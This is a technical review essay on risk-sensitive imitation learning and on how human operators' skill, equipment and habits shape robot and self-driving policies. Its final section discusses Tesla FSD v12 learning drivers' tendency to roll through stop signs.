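In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) compared the spread of returns of experts and their copies on five simulated control tasks. The experts were themselves trained networks, and the copies were made by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to tell the expert's pairs of situation and action from the policy's, and the policy is trained to make its pairs harder to distinguish from the expert's. On several tasks, the copies had bad runs more often than the experts. On the hardest task, controlling a human-like figure, the average reward in the worst tenth of runs was 4,591 for the expert and 1,299 for the copy.

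Their remedy, risk-averse imitation learning, adds the policy's own CVaR to the quantity that training minimises. On the human-like figure, this raised the average of the worst tenth to 4,640, slightly above the expert's. Each of these averages comes from only five runs, the worst tenth of 50.

The method reduces risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences", so it doesn't try to copy them. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the new policy scored 3,728 in its worst tenth of runs, while the expert scored 2,675. This is useful if the aim is a safe robot, but the same training could also turn a bold operator's recordings into a cautious policy.

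Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) tried to bring the expert's own risk into the target, in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their copy should have the lowest possible average cost, subject to a limit on its worst outcomes:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[C^\pi]\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi)\le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{E})$$

Here $C^\pi$ is the copy's total cost over an attempt and $C^E$ is the expert's. They also prove that matching occupancy measures more closely is a poor substitute. If the two measures are within a distance $\delta$, the CVaRs can still differ by at least $\delta/\alpha$ in the worst case. When the worst fraction $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, $\delta/\alpha$ is 20 times $\delta$.

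Lacotte and colleagues criticise the 2017 method for comparing the copy's worst outcomes with the expert's average ones, which leaves out the expert's risk. They also point out that its test tasks were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the policies. They did not see the poor results in bad runs that Santara and colleagues had reported, although they appear to have used the same GAIL code.

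They therefore added randomness to their own tests. In one task, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and a fifth of the pushes in one direction had a random strength between zero and eight times the normal force. The table gives the rewards:

| Policy | Average of all runs | Average of the worst 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL | 296 | 109 |
| Risk-averse imitation learning | 315 | 163 |
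| Risk-sensitive GAIL | 319 | 208 |

The GAIL copy kept 89 per cent of the expert's average reward but only 37 per cent of the expert's reward in the worst runs. Unstable training caused much of this gap. These figures are averages over the last 100 versions of each policy. When Lacotte and colleagues used only the ten best versions on each measure, GAIL scored 258 in its worst runs and their own method scored 278.

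Even if the copy matches B's average and 5 per cent CVaR exactly, it may not have B's attitude to risk. In B's worst 5 per cent of runs, half are collisions that take 130 seconds and half are ordinary late trips that take 30, for an average of 80 seconds. The copy's worst 5 per cent contains collisions that take 110 and 130 seconds and late detours that take 40, but it also averages 80 seconds. Comparing the averages and CVaRs would not reveal this difference.

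If runs are judged by total time, and risk by the worst 5 per cent of runs, the objective of Lacotte and colleagues would select this copy from all the policies that can't see the delay. This is because taking the gap more often would make the worst runs worse than B's, and taking it less often would raise the average time.

### Matching the whole return distribution

Lazzati and Metelli make both objections to the earlier methods: an average and one CVaR describe only a small part of a distribution, and a memoryless policy may be unable to reproduce the rest. They propose return distribution matching, in which the copy's whole return distribution should be as close as possible to the expert's. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance,

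$$W(p,q)=\int \big|F_p(x)-F_q(x)\big|\,dx$$

where $F_p(x)$ is the probability that a return drawn from distribution $p$ is at most $x$. The distance is the least average amount by which returns have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. Between B and the copy it is 5.25 seconds, although their averages are identical. Changing how often the copy takes the gap doesn't help. The distance is smallest when it takes the gap half the time, and it rises to 7 seconds if the copy always or never does.

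A small Wasserstein distance also limits other differences between the return distributions. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the average returns differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the CVaRs by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, the variances differ by at most $4H\epsilon$.

The guarantee is weakest for rare disasters. Suppose a copy has one more collision per hundred runs than its operator, and each collision adds 100 seconds. The distance between them is only 1 second, but the guarantee allows the averages of their worst 5 per cent of runs to differ by as much as 20 seconds.

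A stricter measure, such as total variation distance, would require far more data. This distance treats runs of 30.0 and 30.1 seconds as entirely different outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli construct a problem with $S$ situations and $H$ steps in which even $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ recordings leave a substantial error by this measure, whatever the learning algorithm. With 11 situations and 7 steps, that is 999,999 recordings.

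They also prove that memory is necessary, using a three-step problem. Chance sends the expert to one of two places in the first step. In the second, the expert gets 1 point at one place and nothing at the other. Both places then lead to the same final place, where the expert can take or decline 1 point. This expert takes the last point only after missing the first, so it always finishes with 1.

A memoryless policy must decline the last point with the same probability, $q$, whatever happened before. Its total is 0 with probability $q/2$, 1 with probability $1/2$ and 2 with probability $(1-q)/2$. Whatever $q$ is, half of its runs are 1 point away from the expert's total, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5, and more data cannot reduce it.

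### Letting the policy keep a running total

A policy that used its full history could capture the expert's attitude to risk, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli show that the total reward earned so far is a sufficient summary of the history. Their policy considers the current situation, the step and this total, and chooses each action as often as the expert did when all three were the same.

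The argument resembles the one for ordinary behaviour cloning. The copy and the expert both start with a running total of zero. If the copy reaches each combination of situation and total at one step as often as the expert does, and then chooses actions in the same proportions, it also reaches each combination at the next step as often as the expert does. The running total after the last step is the return, so the copy and the expert have the same distribution of returns.

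In the workshop, the running total at the fork is the delay. A copy that tracks this total learns to take the gap when it is 20 seconds and the detour when it is zero, so the copy matches B in every row of the table.

There can be too many possible running totals to store, since in the worst case every history produces a different one. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to the nearest multiple of a small number $\theta$. This adds an error of at most $H\theta$, and halving $\theta$ roughly doubles the memory the policy needs.

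Their first algorithm, RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning), needs only the recordings and the reward function:

1. Round the reward for each recorded action, and add up the rounded rewards to get the running total before every step.
2. For each combination of step, situation and running total, count how often the expert took each action.
3. Use those shares as the policy's probabilities. Where the expert never met a combination, choose among all the actions with equal probability.

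The second algorithm, RS-KT, also needs a model of how the environment responds to each action:

1. Calculate the rounded total reward of each recording, and make a histogram of the totals.
2. Among all policies that track a running total, find the one whose predicted return distribution is closest to the histogram. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and its unknowns are how often the policy takes each action at each step, situation and running total.
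3. Convert those frequencies into action probabilities.

RS-KT uses the expert's actions only to calculate the totals. Two operators who pass an obstacle on opposite sides, with the same times and the same risks, would produce the same histogram. RS-KT can therefore reproduce an attitude to risk without copying habits that don't affect the return.

This also reduces how much data RS-KT needs. Its proven bound grows with $H^2/\epsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of situations or actions. The bound for RS-BC grows with the number of situations, with $H^6$ and with $1/\epsilon^3$. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by about eight for RS-BC and four for RS-KT. Both bounds are upper limits, so the true requirements may be lower.

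### What the simulations found

Lazzati and Metelli tested both algorithms on sets of 50 randomly generated problems, each with its own artificial expert. They measured the average Wasserstein distance between the expert's return distribution and the copy's. With 10,000 recordings, the results were:

| Test problems | Plain behaviour cloning | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, 2 situations | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
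| 20 steps, 2 situations | 0.151 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| 5 steps, 50 situations | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 steps, 2 situations, coarser rounding | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.106 |
| 5 steps, 2 situations, memoryless expert | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

In the first set, increasing the data from 300 to 10,000 recordings reduced plain behaviour cloning's distance only from 0.072 to 0.068, while RS-BC's fell from 0.022 to 0.005. With only 20 recordings, the two methods were much closer, at 0.099 and 0.081. The problem could therefore be hard to detect with small datasets, because ordinary sampling error is as large as the error from ignoring the running total.

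Plain behaviour cloning did best when the expert was memoryless, meaning that the expert's choices did not depend on earlier events in the run. Tracking a running total that the expert ignored divides the recordings among more cases and leaves fewer examples of each. Before tracking one, an engineer would want some evidence that operators respond to how a run has gone.

RS-KT was more sensitive to rounding. When Lazzati and Meletelli chose the rounding so that it introduced no error, RS-KT's distance in the 20-step problems fell to 0.011. Its data savings should be clearest when there are many situations, so they also tried problems with 300 of them. RS-BC's distance on these problems was still 0.166 after 10,000 recordings. The histogram of returns that RS-KT is designed to match was within 0.043 of the true distribution after only 300 recordings, which implies an error of at most about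 0.086 for the finished policy. They did not run RS-KT on these problems because solving the linear program would have taken too long.

In these tests, Lazzati and Metelli used randomly generated numbers, not human behaviour, to set how the experts' choices depended on past situations and actions. The experts therefore had no deliberate attitude to risk. The tests confirm that ignoring the past can distort the spread of returns, but the size of this effect with human operators remains unknown.

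### When nobody knows the reward

Return distribution matching has so far worked only in small problems where the possible situations can be listed, and both algorithms need the reward function to keep track of the total reward. In the workshop, the engineer can measure the delay with a clock. If B also cared about scratches on the part, the delay alone would give the wrong total, and working out what B cared about is a harder problem.

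Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the engineer knows how the environment responds, a manageable number of recordings is enough to match the expert's return distribution under every reward function at once. The number grows with $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, where $A$ is the number of actions. But the proof assumes that someone can solve a very large optimisation problem, and Lazzati and Metelli give no practical way to solve it.

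*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) works without being given the reward and handles continuous movements. It treats the reward for an action as uncertain and infers its whole distribution. It looks for rewards under which the expert's return distribution is at least as good as the policy's at every level, from the worst runs to the best. It then trains the policy to maximise a chosen risk measure under those rewards.

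In one test, a simulated running robot had a 10 per cent chance of a 70-point penalty at each step above a certain speed. A risk-averse artificial expert scored 3,540 on average. The method used ten recordings of this expert to produce a policy that scored 3,469, while behaviour cloning reached 2,828. Over 200 runs, the method's return distribution was also closer to the expert's than that of an earlier method, which matched only averages.

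However, the designer chooses the risk measure. In most tests it was the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), and the expert had also learned to maximise a CVaR. Wu and colleagues found that other risk measures worked about as well if they were not too far from the expert's actual preference. With a human operator, the designer would have to guess that preference, because Wu and colleagues leave the problem of learning it from demonstrations to future work.

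### Copying a known risk setting

Engineers often train one policy to imitate another, and when they do, they can know the teacher's attitude to risk exactly. The teacher policy learns by trial and error in simulation, using information a real robot wouldn't have, such as the exact positions of obstacles. The student policy then learns to produce the same actions from camera images.

This can recreate the late-robot problem, because the teacher may react to things the student can't see. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes preventing this by training the teacher to act only on information the student can also recover. In the workshop, that would mean hiding the delay from B. The copy could then match B, but B could no longer take the gap only on late trips. B's best way to meet the deadline would be to take the gap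 every time, which succeeds in 95 per cent of runs but doubles the collisions.

Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a risk setting survives this kind of imitation, in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*. Their simulated robot has wheels and an arm, and it learned to reach a target among obstacles and to pick up a cube. A number $\beta$ between −1 and 1 set the teacher's attitude to risk by changing how much weight training gave to bad outcomes. If the worst outcomes have a total probability of $\tau$, their weight becomes

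$$g_\beta(\tau)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\beta\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. At $\beta=0$ nothing changes. Applied to the workshop, a setting of 1 would count the 5 per cent chance of a collision as 26 per cent, and the gap would appear to take 36 seconds on average instead of 15. The robot would prefer the detour at any setting above about 0.36.

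The student received $\beta$ as an input alongside its camera images. For the first 600 episodes, it watched the teacher act. After that, the student acted, and training compared its actions with what the teacher would have done in the same situations.

Groom and colleagues ran the obstacle task 800 times at each setting and compared the rewards of teacher and student. The gap between the two rewards stayed roughly constant as the setting changed, which they take as evidence that the student had learned the teacher's response to risk. The parts of the reward that mattered most to the teacher transferred well, but minor parts, such as penalties for sudden acceleration, showed larger relative differences.

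A constant difference in average reward is weak evidence about risk, since B and the copy also had the same average. A second test was a direct measure of bad runs, using 800 attempts to pick up a cube placed near the limit of the robot's reach. Students with cautious settings earned more in their worst 20 per cent of runs. Those with bold settings earned more on average, but their rewards varied more because they tried to grasp the cube sooner and sometimes got a poor grip. At the extreme settings of −1 and 1, the students only partly behaved as intended.

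The direction of $\beta$'s effect therefore carried over from teacher to student, at least in simulation and for moderate values. But the student received $\beta$ as an input, so it did not have to infer the teacher's attitude to risk from its actions. The student's network also had a memory, and the teacher could supply the right action for any situation the student reached. Recordings of human operators usually don't include a measure of how cautious each person was, and an operator who is no longer available can't show the robot what to do when, for example, it arrives late.

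## Differences between robot operators and what policies keep of them

AIRoA MoMa has no operator labels, but robomimic, a much smaller dataset from 2021, sorts its operators by skill. Researchers still use it to test how uneven demonstrations affect policies. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared six learning methods on its recordings, in which people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream.

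### Six operators in three skill groups

For most of the tasks, six people each recorded 50 demonstrations. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the dataset's labels for these pairs are "better", "okay" and "worse". In the Square task, the robot arm has to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. The table gives success rates on this task for a memoryless policy, trained by plain behaviour cloning, and for a history-dependent one.

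| Who recorded the data | Demonstrations | Average length | Plain cloning | History-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pair | 100 | 185 steps | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay pair | 100 | 265 steps | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse pair | 100 | 357 steps | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and okay pairs | 200 | 225 steps | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better and worse pairs | 200 | 271 steps | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and worse pairs | 200 | 311 steps | 28.7% | 55.3% |
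| All six | 300 | 269 steps | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 151 steps | 78.7% | 84.0% |

The worse pair took almost twice as long as the better pair, and their times varied more, with a standard deviation of 150 steps against 46. Given the same number of demonstrations, plain cloning succeeded less than half as often when it learned from the worse pair as when it learned from the better pair.

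Adding the worse pair's recordings to the better pair's lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent. The worse pair supplied half of the demonstrations in this mixture but 66 per cent of the steps, because they were slower.

The same addition raised the history-dependent policy from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent. Part of the gain may come from having twice as many demonstrations, but plain cloning got worse with the same demonstrations.

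This is probably because people don't act on the present scene alone. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that the control device, the operator's previous actions and the course of the attempt so far may all affect what the operator does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an inexperienced operator holds the gripper still above the nut for 20 steps before lowering it, and an experienced one lowers it at once. The recordings of that position contain 20 steps of waiting and two of descending. A memoryless policy mostly waits there, and its input never changes to indicate that the wait is over. A policy with a memory of recent steps can learn to descend after either a long wait or a smooth approach.

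The sizes of the gains fit this explanation, because memory helped most where the recordings were least uniform. It added 7 points on the better pair's recordings, 17 on the worse pair's and 27 on the two combined. But the network clears its memory at regular intervals, so it can't carry one operator's style through a whole run, unlike the robots with long memories in the workshop example.

Memory may not be the only cause. The history-dependent policy also outputs a mixture of several bell curves, which lets it represent several operators' actions without averaging them. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single predicted action, success on the six-operator recordings fell, including by a relative 58 per cent on a two-arm task. Policies that received exact object positions succeeded 49 to 88 per cent less often when they were also given the gripper's velocity or the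 positions and speeds of the joints, perhaps because the networks overfitted to details the tasks didn't require.

These samples are small, with only two people in each skill group. Each success rate averages three training runs with 50 test attempts per run, and the 73.3 per cent has a standard deviation of 6.2 points. But the pattern was similar on an easier task, placing a can in a bin, where the worse pair's recordings lowered plain cloning's success rate from 83.3 to 76.0 per cent and left the history-dependent policy's at or near 100.

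The figures also come from the best version of each policy, which Mandlekar and colleagues found by testing many versions in the simulator. When they instead chose the version that best predicted held-out demonstrations, or the last version, success fell by 10 to 100 per cent. A policy can therefore predict its operators' actions more accurately and still perform worse at the task.

In another dataset, the demonstrations differ in purpose rather than skill. A single experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can in the bin in one and deliberately failing in the other by throwing it out of the robot's workspace. Plain cloning succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts and the history-dependent policy in 70 per cent. Three other methods also received labels marking which recordings had succeeded, which should have been enough to rule out the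 throws, but they succeeded in only 6, 45 and 75 per cent of attempts.

### Later results on the same recordings

More recent methods do better on robomimic, although they often use something besides imitation. The policy of Koo and colleagues averaged 94.6 per cent on three of the six-operator tasks, including Square. It first imitated the recordings, then practised in the simulator with a reward for success. It also chose the most promising of four candidate actions at each step. This result shows that practice can overcome uneven demonstrations, but it is little evidence of what imitation alone would have kept.

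*NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) edits existing recordings. The method looks for places where an operator took a longer path than necessary between two moments. One network proposes actions to connect those moments more directly, and another predicts whether the actions would reach the later one. The policy then trains on the accepted actions alongside the original recordings. The method can also connect a failed attempt to the remainder of a successful one.

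Ren and colleagues raised average success on three six-operator tasks by 8.4 points over a standard diffusion policy. They used 40 successful demonstrations per task, and 150 failed ones for methods that could use them. On three other tasks, where the demonstrations were already close to optimal, the gains were between zero and 4 points. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from repairing inefficient behaviour.

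Checking the bridges raised success on the two-armed task to 53.2 per cent, from 20.4 per cent with the same number of unchecked bridges.

Ren and colleagues also reviewed videos of physical robots folding sweaters and racking dishes, with 50 attempts per policy and task. The comparison policies failed mainly by repeatedly making a poor movement found in the demonstrations. A robot would fold and unfold the same sleeve, or circle its gripper around the rack for a long time before placing a dish badly.

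A policy without memory could produce such loops even if no operator ever repeated one. Suppose that in every recording, the operator folds a sleeve, undoes it once, folds it again and moves on. The folded sleeve then appears twice per recording, followed once by undoing and once by the next stage. A memoryless policy that samples its actions therefore undoes the fold half of the time. As with the late robot in the previous section, the policy matches the operators' average of one undoing per run but not their spread, since half of its runs have none and one in eight has three or more.

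### How much of a detour a policy keeps

Long demonstrations usually combine several faults, so robomimic can't show which of them a policy picks up. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) tests this more directly. The team, which is connected with the robot maker AgiBot, draws on records of about 207,000 hours of data collection. For its data-quality experiments, it trained π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions.

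The task was to move a block with the right arm and then do the same with the left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 per cent contained pauses and detours. The demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33 per cent longer on average than the clean ones, and about 1.8 times the jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, a measure of how abrupt a movement is.

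| | 0% detours | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path, demonstrations | 0.83 m | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 1.04 m |
| Wrist path, policy | 0.94 m | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 1.13 m |
| Jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk, policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Time to finish, policy | 25.3 s | 28.6 s | 29.5 s | 32.6 s |

To find how much of a fault the policy keeps, the team compared its increase in the policy with its increase in the demonstrations. For path length, going from no detours to 80 per cent gives

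$$\frac{\text{increase in the policy's path}}{\text{increase in the demonstrations' path}}=\frac{0.194\text{ m}}{0.215\text{ m}}\approx 90\%$$

The same calculation for jerk gives about 45 per cent, so the policy kept roughly half of the added abruptness but nearly all of the added distance.

A policy that made each kind of movement as often as its demonstrators did would keep 100 per cent of the extra path, so 90 per cent is close to faithful copying. Jerk probably differs because sudden corrections vary from one recording to the next, and training averages out much of that variation. A detour out and back is a longer, more coherent movement, so a policy that can represent more than one way of doing the task should reproduce it.

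Some roughness survived in other forms. The policy plans its movements in short sequences called chunks, and a new chunk may not start at the speed at which the old one ended. With no detours in the data, the average mismatch in velocity between consecutive chunks was 36 per cent of the old velocity. It rose to 58 per cent in the 20 per cent mixture, although average jerk had barely changed, and to 78 per cent in the 80 per cent mixture. The number of direction reversals rose from 3.2 to 10.0. The team suspects that pauses and corrections pair similar situations with many different actions, which makes successive plans inconsistent, but it has not tested this.

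The robot took 29 per cent longer to finish with 80 per cent detours than with none. Nearly half of that delay had already appeared at 20 per cent detours, when the policy's path had grown by only 3 centimetres. The wrist's average speed while moving hardly changed, so the extra time came from longer paths and more waiting.

The policy also took a longer path than its demonstrators in every mixture. Even with clean data, it moved the wrist 0.94 metres, compared with the operators' 0.83. That difference is about half as large as the whole effect of the detours, so the operators' inefficiency explains only part of the robot's.

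The 90 per cent figure is good evidence that detours can survive training, but it can't be assumed to hold for other robots. The study put the detours into the training data on purpose and used only one task and one kind of policy. Some of its results come from a single training run, and it does not report how many robot attempts these averages are based on.

If the figure holds more widely, it matters for caution as well as clumsiness. An operator who keeps a wide margin around fragile objects also lengthens the path in a consistent direction. Training would probably preserve much of that margin while removing some of the small hesitations. This remains a guess, because no one in this experiment took a detour to avoid a danger.

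### Opposite errors that did not cancel

Another of the team's experiments examined differences between machines, but it is also relevant to whether variety will average out. A robot measures its joint angles from a zero position, which poor calibration can shift by a few degrees. The team added such errors to recordings of a robot passing a test tube from one hand to the other and inserting it in a rack. Each policy learned from 100 recordings and attempted the task 30 times.

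With only accurate recordings, 63.3 per cent of attempts succeeded. The success rate was about the same, at 66.7 per cent, with 25 accurate recordings and 75 faulty ones, but fell to 26.7 per cent when all 100 recordings were faulty. It was only 20 per cent when the errors in half of the recordings were equal and opposite to those in the other half, so that they averaged zero.

The earlier argument about averaging concerned errors in the operators' actions. Here, the recorded actions were correct, because the team stored them as changes in joint angle, and subtracting one angle from another removes a constant error. The error remained in the policy's information about where its arm was. Opposite errors in that information give the network two wrong descriptions of the same posture, and averaging the actions does not supply the right one. A few accurate recordings apparently supplied it, perhaps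 by letting the network rely more on its cameras.

### When the operator knows more than the robot

A third experiment by the Maniformer team tested what happens when operators use information that the recordings lack. A block lay outside the robot's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. The team recorded demonstrations in three ways and gave each resulting policy 30 attempts:

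| How the operator recorded the data | Policy chose the correct hand | Policy moved the block |
|---|---|---|
| Stood beside the robot, saw the block and reached directly | 50% | 33% |
| Saw only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing a hand | 100% | 60% |

In the first two cases, the operators knew which hand to use, but the policies lacked that information, so their choices were guesses. This is the same problem as the hidden doors in Weihs and colleagues' work, now on a physical robot, and more recordings of the same kind would not solve it.

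In the third case, the policy had seen the block before it had to choose. The improvement from 53 to 100 per cent is too large to be chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 27 to 64 points). Leaning over to look lengthens a demonstration, so selecting recordings by speed alone would favour those that teach the robot to guess.

Giving the operator the robot's view did little by itself here, because the operator already knew the answer. It helped more in an experiment with small wheeled robots that push scattered boxes into a central bin. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) first recorded the operator with a view of the whole workspace, then with only the robot's camera view. The camera-only recordings produced substantially better policies in every comparison, although an operator with such a narrow view can't plan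 as well. Each result is an average of only three runs.

Matsumoto and colleagues used a single operator for each task to avoid variation between people. This makes the data more uniform, but no one else's demonstrations offset that operator's habits.

### What novices see on the screen

The display can also change how skilled an operator appears. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, asked 18 novices to put a mug in a box using a simulated robot hand. Six saw the hand's real shape, which hides part of the scene. Six saw only coloured markers, called keypoints, at its fingertips and joints. The other six saw the same markers, but with only those on the thumb and index finger coloured and the rest grey. Four experts also saw the real shape.

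Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained two kinds of policy on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One kind received a three-dimensional scan of the scene together with the hand's measured position. The other received only the locations of the keypoints and of two points on the mug. The policies' success rates are for attempts lasting up to 400 steps:

| Operators and what they saw | Success while recording | Policy with the scan | Policy with keypoints |
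|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 53.3% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all keypoints coloured | 58.7% | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger coloured | 73.5% | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real hand | 90.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The novices who saw only the thumb and index finger in colour were the most successful while recording. Their wrist movements also varied less between attempts than the other novices' did. But among the novice-trained policies, those trained on their demonstrations were the worst when using the scan and narrowly the best when using keypoints.

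Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that a demonstration has to be consistent relative to what the policy observes. An operator who reacts to a marker at the fingertip may behave consistently, but the pattern is harder to find in a scan that doesn't include the marker. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the two kinds of policy also had different network designs, the keypoint policy used an idealised method of locating the mug, and its lead over the next novice group was one point.

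People using the same display still differed in how well they did. Among the six novices who saw the real hand, success rates had a standard deviation of 26 points, more than the 20-point difference between the best and worst displays. With so few people in each group, chance could account for some of the differences between displays.

The experts' recordings produced the best policies with either kind of input, even though every demonstration used for training had succeeded. Part of the experts' advantage therefore remains when the novices' failures are removed.

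Equipment can also make a competent person look hesitant. In a simulated test by the Maniformer team, operators needed about 13 seconds on average to bring a gripper to a target 2 centimetres wide. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds between command and response doubled the time to 26 seconds, and a delay of 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. Operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then corrected. Someone who saw only the recordings might mistake the waiting for caution.

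Operators' speed also depends on the controls. In one task, the robot had to pick something up from the floor and place it on a table behind itself. Operators who controlled every part of the robot with hand controllers took a median of 35.7 seconds. The median was 16.7 seconds when the waist moved automatically and a headset steered the base and head.

### Personal style and practice

Even with the same equipment and task, people settle on different movements. For *TRIP-Bag*, Myers, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) built a pair of robot arms that fits in a suitcase, along with two smaller arms that an operator moves by hand to control them. Ten people who had never operated a robot remotely each made ten attempts at two tasks. In one, both arms hold a toy egg, pull it apart and put the halves in a bowl.

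Myers and colleagues plotted where the two arms met to open the egg. Each of the ten operators had a distinct zone, although they all worked in the same place with the same set-up. Several positions work, so where a person opens the egg is a good example of a habit.

However, part of an operator's personal style may come from the surroundings. When one user repeated the task in several locations, the average meeting point moved. Myers and colleagues attribute this to the height and placement of the equipment, which change the operator's posture. If each person in a dataset works at only one site, researchers can't separate that person's habits from the effects of the equipment setup.

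The researchers see the variety between users as an advantage because varied data can make policies more robust. Policies trained on all 1,238 demonstrations sometimes used different grasps to open the egg, so they had either learned more than one way of doing the task from the demonstrations or produced new ones. The study did not test whether the policies kept the individual users' zones. Researchers could identify individual chess players from 100 games, and an equivalent test for robots would check whether a policy's movements reveal whose demonstrations it learned from.

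Operators also change over time. The Maniformer team followed six people who moved items with a robot while watching a flat screen. At first they managed between about 180 and 400 successful items per hour of effective work, and after five to seven weeks between 790 and 1,030. The fastest operator was initially more than twice as fast as the slowest, but later only about 30 per cent faster. In the team's logs, beginners tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlap the movements, which may partly explain the change.

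The operator's name alone would not be enough to describe the demonstrator. In a dataset recorded over two months, the same person can be a slow beginner in the first week and a fast operator by the last. To separate personal style from the effects of practice and equipment, a dataset would have to record the operator's name, the date, the equipment and what the operator could see.

### Why these recordings reveal little about risk

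None of these studies measured an operator's attitude to risk. They measured success, speed, distance, smoothness and position, each of which can change for reasons unrelated to risk. A slow approach may come from caution, inexperience or a delayed video feed, and a long path may be a safety margin or a mistake.

Contact force looks more promising, because someone who worries about damage should press less hard, but comparisons between operators need to use the same controller. Otherwise, they would reflect differences between controllers more than differences between people. When an experienced operator opened a door with a stiff controller that held to the commanded position, the force peaked at 120.5 newtons in a typical attempt. With a controller that yielded to contact, it peaked at 34.6 newtons.

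Another weakness of simulated tasks is that operators may take chances they would avoid with a physical robot, since dropping a simulated mug loses an attempt, while dropping a real one may leave pieces to sweep up. Written rules for recording can further hide operators' attitudes, because an operator who has to follow a prescribed route isn't choosing it.

A direct measurement would need repeated choices between a safer and a riskier option, such as the detour and the gap in the workshop example, and the odds that each operator faces. These odds are hard to estimate from a normal amount of data. If each person recorded 50 trips, as many as each robomimic operator did for a task, and one of them took the gap half the time, the 95 per cent margin of error on that share would be about 14 points either way.

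Collision rates are harder still to measure because collisions are rare. Even if every operator made all 50 trips through the gap, one with a 5 per cent collision rate would have five or more collisions about one time in ten. An operator with a 10 per cent rate, for whom the gap and the detour take equally long on average, would have two or fewer about as often. The clumsier operator could easily end up with the better record. An operator who always takes the detour provides no data on how often they would collide in the gap.

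## Human drivers' habits in self-driving systems

Unlike in the robot tasks, traffic law sets a public limit on how much risk a driver may take. Many drivers routinely exceed that limit, so a car that learns from them may too.

### Rolling through stop signs

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system made by Tesla. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the person at the wheel has to supervise it and remains legally responsible. Version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, including rules for roundabouts. Version 12 replaced nearly all of that code with a neural network trained on video of people driving.

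Tesla's FSD v12 network had processed 10 million clips from the best drivers Tesla could find by early 2023, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk. Musk told the staff who reviewed the footage to train the system on what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Musk showed version 12 in a live video that August, with Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, in the car. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Elluswamy's remark that only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs, a figure from Tesla's data. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted on it. On the same drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping, so the extra training had not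 fully worked.

The 0.5 per cent figure depends on how a stop is defined. A driver who slows to 1 km/h hasn't stopped under a strict definition, and a looser definition would give a higher share. But even if the true share were ten times as large, 95 per cent of the examples would still show the car rolling through.

A driver who creeps forward at a stop sign saves a second or two and accepts a slightly higher chance of hitting someone they failed to see. Much of that risk falls on pedestrians and cyclists, who gain nothing from the saved time, so a regulator may call the habit a bias even if it suits the driver. In 2023, US road-safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy this and similar habits.

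### Why more drivers would not help

Nearly all drivers fail to stop fully at stop signs, so training on more drivers would not remove the habit. If Elluswamy's figure is right, a policy that samples its actions would stop fully at one stop sign in 200, and one that always takes the most likely action would never stop fully.

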